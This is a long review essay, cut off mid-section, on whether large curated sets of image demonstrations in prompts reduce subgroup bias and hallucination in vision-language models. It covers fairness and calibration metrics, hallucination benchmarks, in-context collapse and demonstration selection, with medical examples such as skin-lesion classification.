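# Whether large, carefully chosen sets of prompt examples reduce subgroup bias and hallucination in vision-language models

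## The question and how bias and hallucination are measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In-context learning adapts such a model to a task without changing its weights, the numerical settings produced by training. The user puts solved examples in the prompt before the new image and question, called the query, and the model learns the task from these examples. Each example is called a demonstration or a shot, and here it usually consists of an image, a question and the correct answer. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a few-shot prompt has up to about a hundred, and a many-shot prompt has more.

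Much of the interest comes from medicine. Conventional training often takes tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled images, as Xu, Janizek and colleagues point out in *BiasICL* (2025), and patient privacy and the demands on doctors' time make such collections hard to assemble. A few hundred are much easier to find. But a model that adapts to a task from examples in its prompt may still perform worse for some groups of patients than for others, and may still describe things that aren't in the image.

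### What the prompt contains

Suppose a clinic wants a model to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A prompt with four demonstrations could contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | Image | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Lesion on light skin | Benign or malignant? | Benign |
| Demonstration | Lesion on light skin | Benign or malignant? | Malignant |
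| Demonstration | Lesion on dark skin | Benign or malignant? | Benign |
| Demonstration | Lesion on dark skin | Benign or malignant? | Malignant |
| Query | New lesion | Benign or malignant? | (left to the model) |

The four demonstrations here were chosen so that the base rate, the share of cases with the positive label (malignant), is 50% for each skin tone. Demonstrations chosen by a rule like this form a curated set. If both malignant examples had come from dark skin and both benign ones from light skin, the overall base rate would still be 50%, but the prompt would show cancer in every dark-skinned patient and in no light-skinned one.

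A model reads its prompt as tokens, small units of text or image, and its context window limits how many it can take in at once. Images fill the window quickly. Claude models divide an image into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and use one token per block, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 1,296 tokens, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies their number by 1.2, giving 1,229 tokens for a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. For the older GPT-4o, OpenAI first shrinks the same photograph, then counts 85 tokens plus 170 for each 512-pixel square, for a total of 765.

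These token counts explain why large sets of image demonstrations have only recently become possible. Researchers first showed the method at scale in 2020 with GPT-3, a text model whose 2,048-token window would have been too small for three such photographs even if it had accepted images. GPT-4o's 128,000-token window holds roughly 165 of them, before any text. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted up to a million tokens in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a current input limit of 922,000 tokens, enough for about 750 photographs at 1,229 tokens each, or more if they are smaller. OpenAI also limits each request to 1,500 images, and Anthropic limits each to 600.

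### The question from 2024

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of many-shot prompts with images. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 demonstrations on 14 datasets, and performance rose on most of them. They called for future research on hallucinations and biases in this setting, including whether "carefully curated and large sets of demonstrating examples can reduce biases" across subgroups.

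They did not test for bias or hallucination. They measured accuracy, the F1 score (which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right) and, for locating objects, the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Two design choices matter for follow-up work. For the classification tasks, they drew equal numbers of demonstrations per class, except in one dataset with several labels per image, where they could only balance the classes approximately. Most of their sets were therefore already curated by label, though not by patient group. And when a model declined to answer, which happened rarely, they repeated the query until it answered. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it removes abstentions from the results, including those where the image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

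An answer to the 2024 question has to separate the number of demonstrations, how they were chosen, and the outcome under study. Adding 100 photographs of dark skin to a prompt, for example, changes both its length and its composition, and either could explain a smaller gap afterwards. Xu and colleagues, working with skin photographs and chest X-rays, tested the two separately. In some experiments they held the number of demonstrations constant and varied the share of positive labels, and in others they fixed the base rates and increased the number. Selection also involves more than label counts. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) compares random selection, selection by similarity to the query and selection by clustering, and reports inconsistent effects on fairness from all three.

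Xu and colleagues describe two biases that can arise from the composition of the demonstration set. In majority label bias, the model tends to predict whichever label is more frequent in the demonstrations. Group majority label bias is the same tendency within a subgroup. For example, when the query shows dark skin, the model tends to predict the label that is more frequent among the dark-skin demonstrations. A set that looks balanced overall can still cause group majority label bias, as the altered version of the clinic's prompt would.

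### Measuring gaps between groups

Let $y$ be the true label and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, each 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, and let $G$ be the patient's group. The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the best-served group minus that of the worst-served one:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \max_g \Pr(\hat{y}=y \mid G=g) - \min_g \Pr(\hat{y}=y \mid G=g)$$

The prediction gap compares how often the model gives the positive answer in groups $a$ and $b$, whether or not the answer is right:

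$$\text{prediction gap} = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid G=b) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid G=a)$$

If the disease is more common in group $b$, even a perfect model has a prediction gap. Xu and colleagues therefore build test sets in which the disease is equally common in both groups, so that any consistent difference in predictions comes from the model.

Equalized odds, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), takes the true label into account:

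$$\Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid G=a,\, y=k) = \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid G=b,\, y=k), \quad k \in \{0,1\}$$

The condition requires the model to correctly classify the same share of malignant lesions in both groups ($k=1$) and to wrongly classify the same share of benign lesions as malignant ($k=0$). A perfect model satisfies it whatever the base rates. A simple measure of distance from equalized odds is the larger of the two absolute differences between the groups, here called the equalized odds gap.

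A hypothetical example shows how the measures behave. Groups A and B have 50 people each, and in each group 10 lesions are malignant and 40 are benign. Initially, the model catches 8 of the 10 cancers in group A and raises 3 false alarms, so it classifies 45 people correctly. In group B it catches 6 cancers and raises 11 false alarms, so it classifies 35 correctly. One set of demonstrations makes the model worse on group A, where it now catches 6 cancers and raises 9 false alarms, and leaves group B's results unchanged. A different set leaves group A's initial results unchanged and improves group B's to 8 cancers caught and 5 false alarms.

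| | Right in A | Right in B | Accuracy gap | Prediction gap | Equalized odds gap | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 20 points | 12 points | 20 points | 6 | 14 |
| A gets worse | 37 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 4 points | 4 points | 5 points | 8 | 20 |
| B gets better | 45 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 4 points | 4 points | 5 points | 4 | 8 |

All three gap measures give the same value for both changes, even though one causes two more missed cancers and helps nobody, while the other prevents two. Philosophers call the harmful version levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues against it because it takes something valuable from one group without directly benefiting the other; only a strict commitment to equality above everything else, or some indirect later benefit, could still justify it. Neither justification sounds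 persuasive for cancer screening. Harm to one group is a practical concern, since Xu and colleagues found a case in which demonstrations improved results for one skin-tone group at the other's expense. A study that reports a smaller gap must therefore also report each group's accuracy.

Groups of 50 are also realistic, since Xu and colleagues used test sets of 104 skin images and 100 chest X-rays, each split evenly between two groups. At that size, one patient changes a group's accuracy by about two points. A rough 95% interval around the initial 20-point gap in the invented case runs from 5 to 35 points, and a four-point gap would be indistinguishable from zero.

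Confidence can be unequal as well. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out step by step. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between the share of correct answers and the average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the differences with larger bins counting for more:

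$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) pairs this with the maximum calibration error, the difference in the worst bin, for high-risk uses. Either figure can mislead if it is computed only for all groups together. Suppose the model in the invented case attaches 80% confidence to every answer at the start. It is right about 80 of the 100 people, so its overall calibration error is zero. But it is right 90% of the time in group A and 70% in group B, so it is underconfident by 0.10 in group A and overconfident by 0.10 in group B. A doctor who relied on the stated confidence would trust the model too much for patients in group B.

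### Gaps in recent open models

Face verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, gives an idea of how large such gaps remain when the prompt has no demonstrations. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Eight are general-purpose, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had additional training on faces. Each prompt showed two faces and asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the same person. The researchers dropped one general-purpose model because it produced only two distinct scores.

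The system counts a pair as a match if its score is at or above a chosen threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. The equal error rate is the value at which the two rates are equal, and 50% corresponds to guessing.

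On Racial Faces in-the-Wild, a dataset with 6,000 pairs for each of four ethnic groups, all eight remaining models had their highest equal error rate for the African group. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate, had a rate of 21.2% for Asian faces and 35.3% for African faces. These rates were calculated with a separate threshold for each group. With a single threshold for everyone, which a deployed system would normally use, the disparity was far larger. The highest false match rate was 47.8 percentage points above the lowest and 4.76 times as high, which implies rates of about 61% and 13%. On the other dataset, IJB-C, the Caucasian group had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models. Disparities therefore persist across datasets, but the group with the most errors depends on the model and the test images.

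The benchmark also includes a model that scores well on fairness because it is inaccurate. On Racial Faces in-the-Wild, Ovis1.5 had an equal error rate of 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. It could hardly tell matching from non-matching faces in any group, so its errors were spread almost evenly. It therefore had the lowest Gini coefficient of false match rates, 0.020, compared with 0.293 for FaceLLM-8B, where zero means equal rates in all groups. Random guessing would also satisfy equalized odds, another fairness measure. Accuracy and fairness need not conflict, though. On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B had both the lowest equal error rate, 5.1%, and the smallest difference in false match rates between women and men at the corresponding threshold, 0.1 percentage points.

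Every result here is zero-shot. Öztürk and colleagues list the effect of in-context examples as one topic for later study, so the benchmark documents the problem but does not test whether such examples reduce it.

### Measuring hallucination

A hallucination is an answer that asserts something the image does not support. The term covers several kinds of failure that need different tests, and prompt examples may affect each kind differently.

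Made-up objects have the oldest standard measure. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined object hallucination as the mention of objects that are not in the scene, and introduced a score called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions, one that counts named objects and one that counts captions, which in their setting are single sentences:

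$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one example, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contained no bench. The caption names three objects (person, phone, bench) and one is invented, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. Another model's caption left out the bench and scored zero on both. Yet CIDEr, a common score for how closely a caption resembles human ones, was higher for the caption with the bench (0.87 against 0.54). A higher score for general caption quality is therefore poor evidence that a model invents fewer objects. CHAIR is also limited, because it checks only 80 everyday kinds of object against human annotations and does not count an invented colour or tumour.

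Some wrong answers reflect a training prior instead of the image. A training prior is an expectation that a model learned in training, such as that birds have two legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar subjects, for example by giving birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five models to count. Average accuracy was 17.05%. The bias rate, which is the share of answers that match prior knowledge but are wrong for the altered image, was 75.70%. "Bias" here means reliance on prior knowledge, not differences between demographic groups.

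Later models do better but still have this weakness. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. Of the errors, 77% gave the usual count. This is persuasive evidence that the models rely on the usual count, because a model that was simply poor at counting should make more scattered errors. Bias and hallucination can also overlap. A model that reports four legs on a three-legged dog has invented a leg because dogs usually have four.

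*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) defines a question as unanswerable if the visual evidence it requires is absent or insufficient. The right response to such a question is to abstain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models on 2,079 items and reports that they rarely abstained under standard prompting. They did abstain when the image or text evidence was missing, but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence.

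Tests of abstention are easy to get wrong. If a benchmark lists "unanswerable" as a choice, the prompt suggests abstaining, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would decline unprompted. Artificial test images can also reveal the answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* cites a benchmark that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A classifier given only the images, without the questions, could identify the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy.

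The score also has to penalise excessive caution, since a model that declines every question never hallucinates. *Beyond Task Performance* (Shukor, Rame and colleagues, 2023) used a set of questions of which about 22% had nothing to do with the image. It scored abstention with an F1 score, which falls if a model answers these questions or refuses sensible ones, and measured invented objects separately with CHAIR. As the number of demonstrations grew beyond four, abstention improved, but most of the models invented more objects.

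## What more demonstrations do to overall accuracy

In Jiang and colleagues' 2024 test on 14 datasets, larger demonstration sets usually made the models more accurate, often by a lot. Ten of the datasets involve classification, on subjects such as skin lesions, eye disease, chest X-rays, satellite images, wild animals and pet breeds. Two consist of questions about radiology or satellite images, and in the last two the model has to draw a box around a bridge or a lung lesion. For classification, the researchers picked demonstrations at random within each class.

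### Log-linear gains and V-shaped curves

Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on 13 of the 14 datasets. On HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions in seven categories, its accuracy rose from 33.3% without demonstrations to 56.5% at best, and about 16 of those 23 points came from demonstrations beyond the first seven. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten categories, its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 74.2%. On eight datasets, accuracy was still rising with the largest set of demonstrations tested. On the other six, it peaked earlier, and the full set gave similar or slightly lower accuracy.

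The gains were roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in the number of demonstrations added about the same number of percentage points. Jiang and colleagues turn this into a measure of data efficiency. They fit a straight line to accuracy $A$ against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations $N$, and force it through the zero-shot score:

$$A(N) \approx A(0) + \beta \log_{10}(N+1)$$

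The slope $\beta$ is the efficiency. If $x_i = \log_{10}(N_i+1)$ for each size tested, the least-squares slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i x_i \,(A(N_i) - A(0))}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HAM10000, $A(0)$ is 33.33% and $\beta$ is 6.94 points. The line predicts 39.6% with 7 demonstrations, 47.2% with 99 and 53.5% with all 805 in the pool. The measured score with 7 was about 40%, so the line fits this dataset fairly well. It also implies steeply diminishing returns, since a clinic with 99 labelled photographs would need 900 more to gain another seven points.

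GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, but much less smoothly. On several of them, accuracy dropped sharply with the first demonstrations and recovered only as the set grew, producing a V-shaped curve. In an extreme case, Oxford Pets, GPT-4o's best score of 94.1% was 11 points above its zero-shot score, yet its efficiency was negative (−3.72) because the fitted line averages over the dip. Someone who tried only a few demonstrations on such a task would wrongly conclude that demonstrations don't help.

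The measured accuracy scores are a safer guide than the published efficiencies, some of which are hard to reconcile with the definition of efficiency. Gemini's value for EuroSAT, 20.61, implies 98% accuracy with 1,000 demonstrations, 24 points above the best score the researchers measured.

Even with more demonstrations, both models stayed close to chance on DrugOOD Assay, where the model predicts from a picture of a molecule whether a drug binds to its target. The best scores were 55.0% for GPT-4o and 55.5% for Gemini, and guessing would give 50%. On FIVES, a set of retinal images, GPT-4o gained only six points at best, while Gemini gained 29. Across the ten classification datasets, both models gained an average of 17 points at the best set size, but that size is the one that scored best on the test images. A user who has to choose the size in advance would probably gain less.

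Two models with openly available weights, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from the demonstrations.

### What a query costs

Long prompts are expensive because the provider charges per token and each query includes the whole demonstration set. Jiang and colleagues measured cost and waiting time for Gemini 1.5 Pro at its preview price of $7 per million input tokens. They then put 50 queries into one prompt so that they all shared the same demonstrations.

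| Dataset and demonstrations | Cost per query, alone | Cost per query, batched | Time per query, alone | Time per query, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, none | $0.0038 | $0.0038 | 2.2 s | 0.23 s |
| HAM10000, 350 | $0.842 | $0.088 | 17.3 s | 0.54 s |
| TerraIncognita (wild animals), none | $0.0037 | $0.0038 | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| TerraIncognita, 810 | $1.842 | $0.041 | 34.9 s | 1.7 s |

For the animal photographs, $1.84 spread over 50 queries is 3.7 cents per query, and each query's own image adds 0.4 cents. With a suitable batch size, accuracy did not fall substantially on any dataset.

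Without demonstrations, batching even raised accuracy on some datasets, and the researchers investigated why on two of them. They first added 49 unlabelled images, all from one class, to a single query. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points on TerraIncognita and fell by 2.6 on UCMerced, a set of aerial images. With 49 unlabelled images drawn from all classes, accuracy was 6.5 and 4.5 points above the single-query score. Adding the model's own earlier answers for those images raised accuracy by a further 5.5 and 2.7 points.

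Even unlabeled images can therefore change a model's answers. This matters for bias as well as cost, because in a batch each patient's context includes the other patients' images. Curating only the demonstrations does not control that part of the prompt.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have long since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the finding about open-weight models is also dated. *QCalEval* (2026) tests whether models can read the plots that physicists use to calibrate quantum computers. With five labelled examples in the prompt instead of none, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the classification task rose from 44.4 to 84.7, and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B's rose almost as high, from 49.2 to 81.5. But all five models tested from another open family, Qwen3.5, did best with one example and got worse with more. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, had the lowest peak of the five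 (34.9) and a steeper decline.

MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Kimi-VL-A3B, from two other open families, showed a similar peak and decline. So some open models can now learn from demonstrations, but neither size nor release date reliably predicts which ones do.

### When correct demonstrations lower accuracy

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) is the most detailed study of such failures. It covers 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters and four commercial ones. The main task, CIFAR-4, is to sort small photographs into four categories, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Qwen2-VL-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, classified 94% of the photographs correctly with no demonstrations and 38% with 64 correctly labelled demonstrations. It kept answering with valid category names, so formatting errors don't explain the drop.

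For this model, nearly all the drop in accuracy came with the first demonstration, which took it from 94% to 43%. Accuracy recovered to 61% with two demonstrations, then settled in the low 40s and drifted down as more were added. Rostami instead describes the collapse as happening while demonstrations accumulate.

Once the prompt included one demonstration, 83% of the model's answers repeated that demonstration's label. Since the four categories are equally common, a copied label is right for about a quarter of the queries. If the model was also right every time it did not copy, its accuracy would be 25 + 17 = 42%, almost exactly what Rostami measured. The model could apparently still recognise the images but usually copied the label instead.

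Accuracy on CIFAR-4 fell to some degree in eight of the 11 open models. The worst results came from LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 4% with eight demonstrations and to zero with 64, far below chance. By that point, however, between 90% and 98% of its outputs were not valid labels. The model was failing to produce answers, so Rostami rightly bases the later analysis on Qwen2-VL-2B instead.

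Among the commercial models, Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 held up, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% to 12% accuracy with four demonstrations and then partly recovered. The drop is too large to blame on the small test set of 24 to 40 queries, but it comes from a single run, so an unlucky choice of demonstrations could have contributed. Formatting may also have contributed, since Rostami notes that the commercial models tended to give wordy answers and describes a stricter prompt for one-word answers only in the test with arbitrary labels. The result is weak evidence about how often strong models fail, but it is a reason to check a strong model before relying on it with demonstrations.

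### Surviving demonstrations and learning from them

In that other test, Rostami replaced the category names with arbitrary words, so every cat in the prompt might be labeled "alpha". A model can't have learned such a rule in training, so if it scores above 25%, it must have learned the rule from the demonstrations. The ordinary test, with real names, measures whether a model keeps the ability it already had. The CIFAR-4 results for five of the models show that a model can do one without the other.

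| Model | Real names, no demonstrations → most | Arbitrary labels, no demonstrations → most | Keeps its accuracy? | Learns the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% | No | No |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 84% → 25% | 16% → 16% | No | No |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% | Yes | No |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% | Mostly | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% | Yes | Yes |

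The larger sets here have 8 or 16 demonstrations. Rostami sorts the open models into three regimes: those that collapse and don't learn, those that hold steady but ignore the new rule, and those that hold steady and learn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits none of them, because it collapsed with real names but learned the arbitrary ones. The other three commercial models also learned the arbitrary names, each reaching between 50% and 89% with eight demonstrations.

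SmolVLM-2B is the worrying case for work on bias because it learns almost nothing from demonstrations. Adding them barely changes its accuracy, and even a carefully chosen set could hardly correct such a model's errors on any group.

Rostami draws the lines between the regimes generously, counting Qwen2-VL-7B as immune to collapse even though it lost 17 points on CIFAR-4. The measurements are also noisy, with 25 queries per condition in each run. With arbitrary labels and no demonstrations, every model should score about 25%, yet scores ranged from 8% to 50% across models and tasks.

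Rostami attributes the differences to how developers trained the models to follow instructions, because neither size nor architecture predicts which models collapse. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training.

The pattern is milder on open-ended questions. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 70% to 62% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, while the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 72% to 74%. Both models improved on ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions, the smaller one from 18% to 29%. Rostami's explanation is that demonstrations help when they show the model how to answer and hurt when they interfere with a judgement it could already make. The second part of this explanation is less certain, since Qwen2-VL-2B also fell from 100% to 44% on simple drawn shapes.

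### Where the fault lies

In a vision-language model, a network called the vision encoder turns an image into numbers, and a small connector passes them into a language model made of many layers. To find out which of these parts fails when the prompt includes demonstrations, Rostami froze Qwen2-VL-2B and added a small trainable component, called an adapter, to one part at a time. Rostami trained each adapter on prompts with arbitrary labels, then tested whether the model could learn from demonstrations. The figures below are accuracy with arbitrary labels and 16 demonstrations.

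| Where Rostami placed the adapter | Simple shapes | CIFAR-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 39% | 34% |
| Connector | 91% | 69% |
| Early language layers | 96% | 64% |
| Middle language layers | 63% | 59% |
| Late language layers | 8% | 23% |

The early and late adapters were about the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Rostami concludes that the problem is in the connector and the early and middle layers, where the model joins image and text, and not in the late layers, which turn a decision into words. An adapter trained only on shapes also helped with tasks outside its training. With it, Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 34% to 71% on CIFAR-4 and reached 60% on pictures of clothing.

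An adapter near the connector clearly restored the model's ability to use demonstrations, and it did so less consistently in two other small models. The late adapter's failure is harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the late adapter reached 59%, below the middle adapter's 77% but well above the 38% without an adapter. The paper is also inconsistent about the training target, which is the arbitrary label in the equations but the true class name in the description of the experiment. If the description is correct, the late adapter's 8% might only mean that it had learned to give real names, which the test counts as wrong.

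An adapter changes the model's weights, so only someone with access to them can apply it. For users of a commercial model, Rostami suggests measuring on a small sample how often the answers repeat the last demonstration's label, and using few enough demonstrations to keep that rate low. The check is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But limiting the demonstrations this way did not restore learning. In a comparison on Qwen2-VL-2B with arbitrary labels, it scored 21%, compared with 38% for the plain prompt with 16 demonstrations and 78% for the adapter.

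### Learning the task or learning the format

Even when accuracy rises, the model may not have learned much about the task. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared demonstrations from the same dataset as the queries with demonstrations from another dataset of the same type. The accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an older open model, rose steadily with demonstrations from the same dataset but barely rose with those from the other, although these were also correct answers to questions about images. This is partly because demonstrations from the same dataset show the model which form the answer should take. The scoring required an exact match, and at least one correct answer was marked wrong because it had two words instead of one.

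The researchers then tested newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with up to eight demonstrations. For the models trained to reason step by step, they added written reasoning to each demonstration. On three datasets that require reasoning, zero-shot accuracy was higher than few-shot accuracy in 25 of 42 comparisons, with two ties, even though the few-shot figure was the best of four set sizes. On OK-VQA, a dataset of short factual questions scored by matching words, 10 of 12 models improved. Llama 3.2 Vision, which had gained nothing in Jiang and colleagues' test, improved the most, from 20.1% to 44.0%.

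However, format is unlikely to explain Jiang and colleagues' main results. Their classification prompts listed the possible answers and specified the layout of the reply even without demonstrations, and Gemini's accuracy kept rising long after a few examples would have made the format obvious. Rostami's test with arbitrary labels shows that at least some models learn more than format from demonstrations, since a model can't get those labels right from format alone. Huang and colleagues' findings are best read as a warning about small sets of demonstrations and about benchmarks where scores depend on wording.

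### What selection adds in a large set

Choosing the right demonstrations matters a great deal when a prompt has room for only a few, but much less when it has hundreds, at least for average accuracy on text. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared random demonstrations with ones retrieved for each query because they shared words with it. On Banking-77, a dataset of customers' messages to a bank in 77 categories, retrieval beat random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. This is unsurprising, because a single random message has about a 1 in 77 chance of showing the right category, while 1,500 contain about 19 from each.

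Bertsch and colleagues also restricted the model so that it processed each demonstration using only others near it in the prompt, but could still use all of them when processing the query. Accuracy hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the model mainly finds relevant examples in a long prompt rather than combining all the examples into a general rule. If the same holds for images, accuracy on a query about dark skin would depend mostly on whether the prompt contains useful examples of dark skin, and hundreds of other examples would add little.

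Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, tested selection more broadly, with three models and 18 text datasets. They compared random selection with four alternatives: examples similar to the query, examples that differ from each other, examples ordered from easy to hard, and only hard examples. With 64 demonstrations, the alternatives were significantly better in 18 of 216 comparisons. Chance alone could produce up to about 11 such results at the 95% threshold they used. To explain why the alternatives rarely did better, they represented each example as a point in space and found that 64 examples, however chosen, already covered more than 80% of the volume that the full dataset occupied.

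However, Golchin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, report that two selection strategies requiring little computation consistently beat random selection at this scale with Gemini Pro and Flash. The better one groups the test samples into clusters and picks demonstrations close to the centre of each. Both studies treat random selection as a strong baseline in large sets, but they differ on whether a well-designed method can still improve on it.

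Adding demonstrations can also lower accuracy on text-only tasks. Baek and colleagues found that accuracy generally began to fall once the demonstrations took up more than about a quarter of the context window. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The model scored 78.0% with 256 demonstrations and 66.7% with 1,024. On nearly all of their datasets, Bertsch and colleagues saw no such decline. They used short classification examples, which may be easier for a model to find in a long prompt than the summaries and reasoning problems on which Baek and colleagues saw the sharpest drops.

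The gain from extra demonstrations also depends on the number of possible answers. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how well models detect illicit promotion, accuracy on yes-or-no decisions levelled off at about 16 to 32 demonstrations, whereas accuracy with several categories was still rising at 128. In Jiang and colleagues' results, Gemini likewise had its two lowest efficiencies, 2.03 and 3.00, on the only tasks with two possible answers, drug binding and tumour detection. A clinic that asks only whether a lesion is benign or malignant may therefore get most of the available gain from a few dozen example photographs.

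### Order, irrelevant examples and wrong labels

Large text prompts are also less sensitive to the order of their demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. Baek and colleagues saw no effect from placing the most similar examples first or last. But when Bertsch and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by label, accuracy on a dataset with 151 categories fell by 25.7 points at 1,169 demonstrations. Someone who curates a set by hand could easily do this by accident, for instance by listing all the benign lesions and then all the malignant ones. Shuffling the finished set is an easy way to avoid the problem.

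The evidence on images comes from much smaller sets of examples, and their order can matter a great deal. For *SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025), nine doctors and two medical students wrote 111 problems, each with a query and 2 to 19 demonstrations designed to teach the task. The demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of eight points across 15 models, but seven of the models still did worse than a baseline that picks one of the demonstrated answers at random. GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.9%, while LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, fell from 21.7% to 10.2%. Adding examples beyond the first two did not reliably help.

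The researchers then took 69 problems in which at least one demonstration had the same answer as the query, and varied that demonstration's position. Accuracy rose by up to 71 points when it came last and fell by up to 47 when it came first. Copying the most recent label would produce this pattern, which matches what Rostami saw in Qwen2-VL-2B. Whoever writes the prompts for a small benchmark could therefore easily inflate a model's accuracy by unintentionally putting the most relevant demonstration last.

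Rieff and colleagues also added one irrelevant example to each problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.1% in relative terms when the example came from anywhere in the collection, and by 9.5% when it came from the same medical specialty. In absolute terms, accuracy fell only from 24.9% to about 22.6%, and the uncertainty for each model was larger than that drop. Most of the nine models got worse, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved, so the direction of the effect is believable but its size is uncertain. An irrelevant example also takes up a far larger share of a prompt with four demonstrations than of one with 400.

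Wrong labels seem to have a similar effect. In Baek and colleagues' text experiments, they did little harm to accuracy when they made up less than about a quarter of the demonstrations. Above that share, accuracy fell clearly, and it fell most on unfamiliar tasks such as translation into Bemba or Ewe.

### Why the average is not enough

Together, these results suggest that a set of correct demonstrations may help a lot, do nothing or destroy an ability the model already had, depending on the model. Comparing the demonstrations with a zero-shot prompt takes little compute, and the comparison has to be repeated for every new model.

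Demonstrations can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for a subgroup, and readers could not detect this from Jiang and colleagues' overall scores. Suppose a test set contains 180 images of light skin and 20 of dark skin, and the model classifies 60% of each group correctly without demonstrations. With demonstrations, the number it classifies correctly rises from 108 to 122 for light skin and falls from 12 to 8 for dark skin. Overall accuracy then rises from 60% to 65%, while accuracy on dark skin falls from 60% to 40%.

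The reassuring findings about large sets also concern average accuracy, which can hide errors in small groups. Random selection may do as well as any other method on average, but if a group makes up 2% of the pool, 64 random demonstrations have a 27% chance of including nobody from that group. Average accuracy can also hide the effect of wrong labels. If a group supplies a tenth of the demonstrations and all its labels are wrong, only 10% of the whole set is mislabeled, which is few enough to barely affect average accuracy. Experiments therefore need to measure each group separately to show whether demonstrations should be chosen by patient group.

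## What demonstrations do to gaps between patient groups

The most direct evidence comes from *BiasICL*, in which Xu and colleagues varied the demonstrations and measured the results for each patient group. With balanced demonstrations, one model that had almost no gap developed one, and another model's large gap shrank only a little. Xu and colleagues had expected demonstrations from diverse patients to make the models fairer, because training on diverse images had done so for older skin-cancer classifiers.

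### Why an improvement seemed likely

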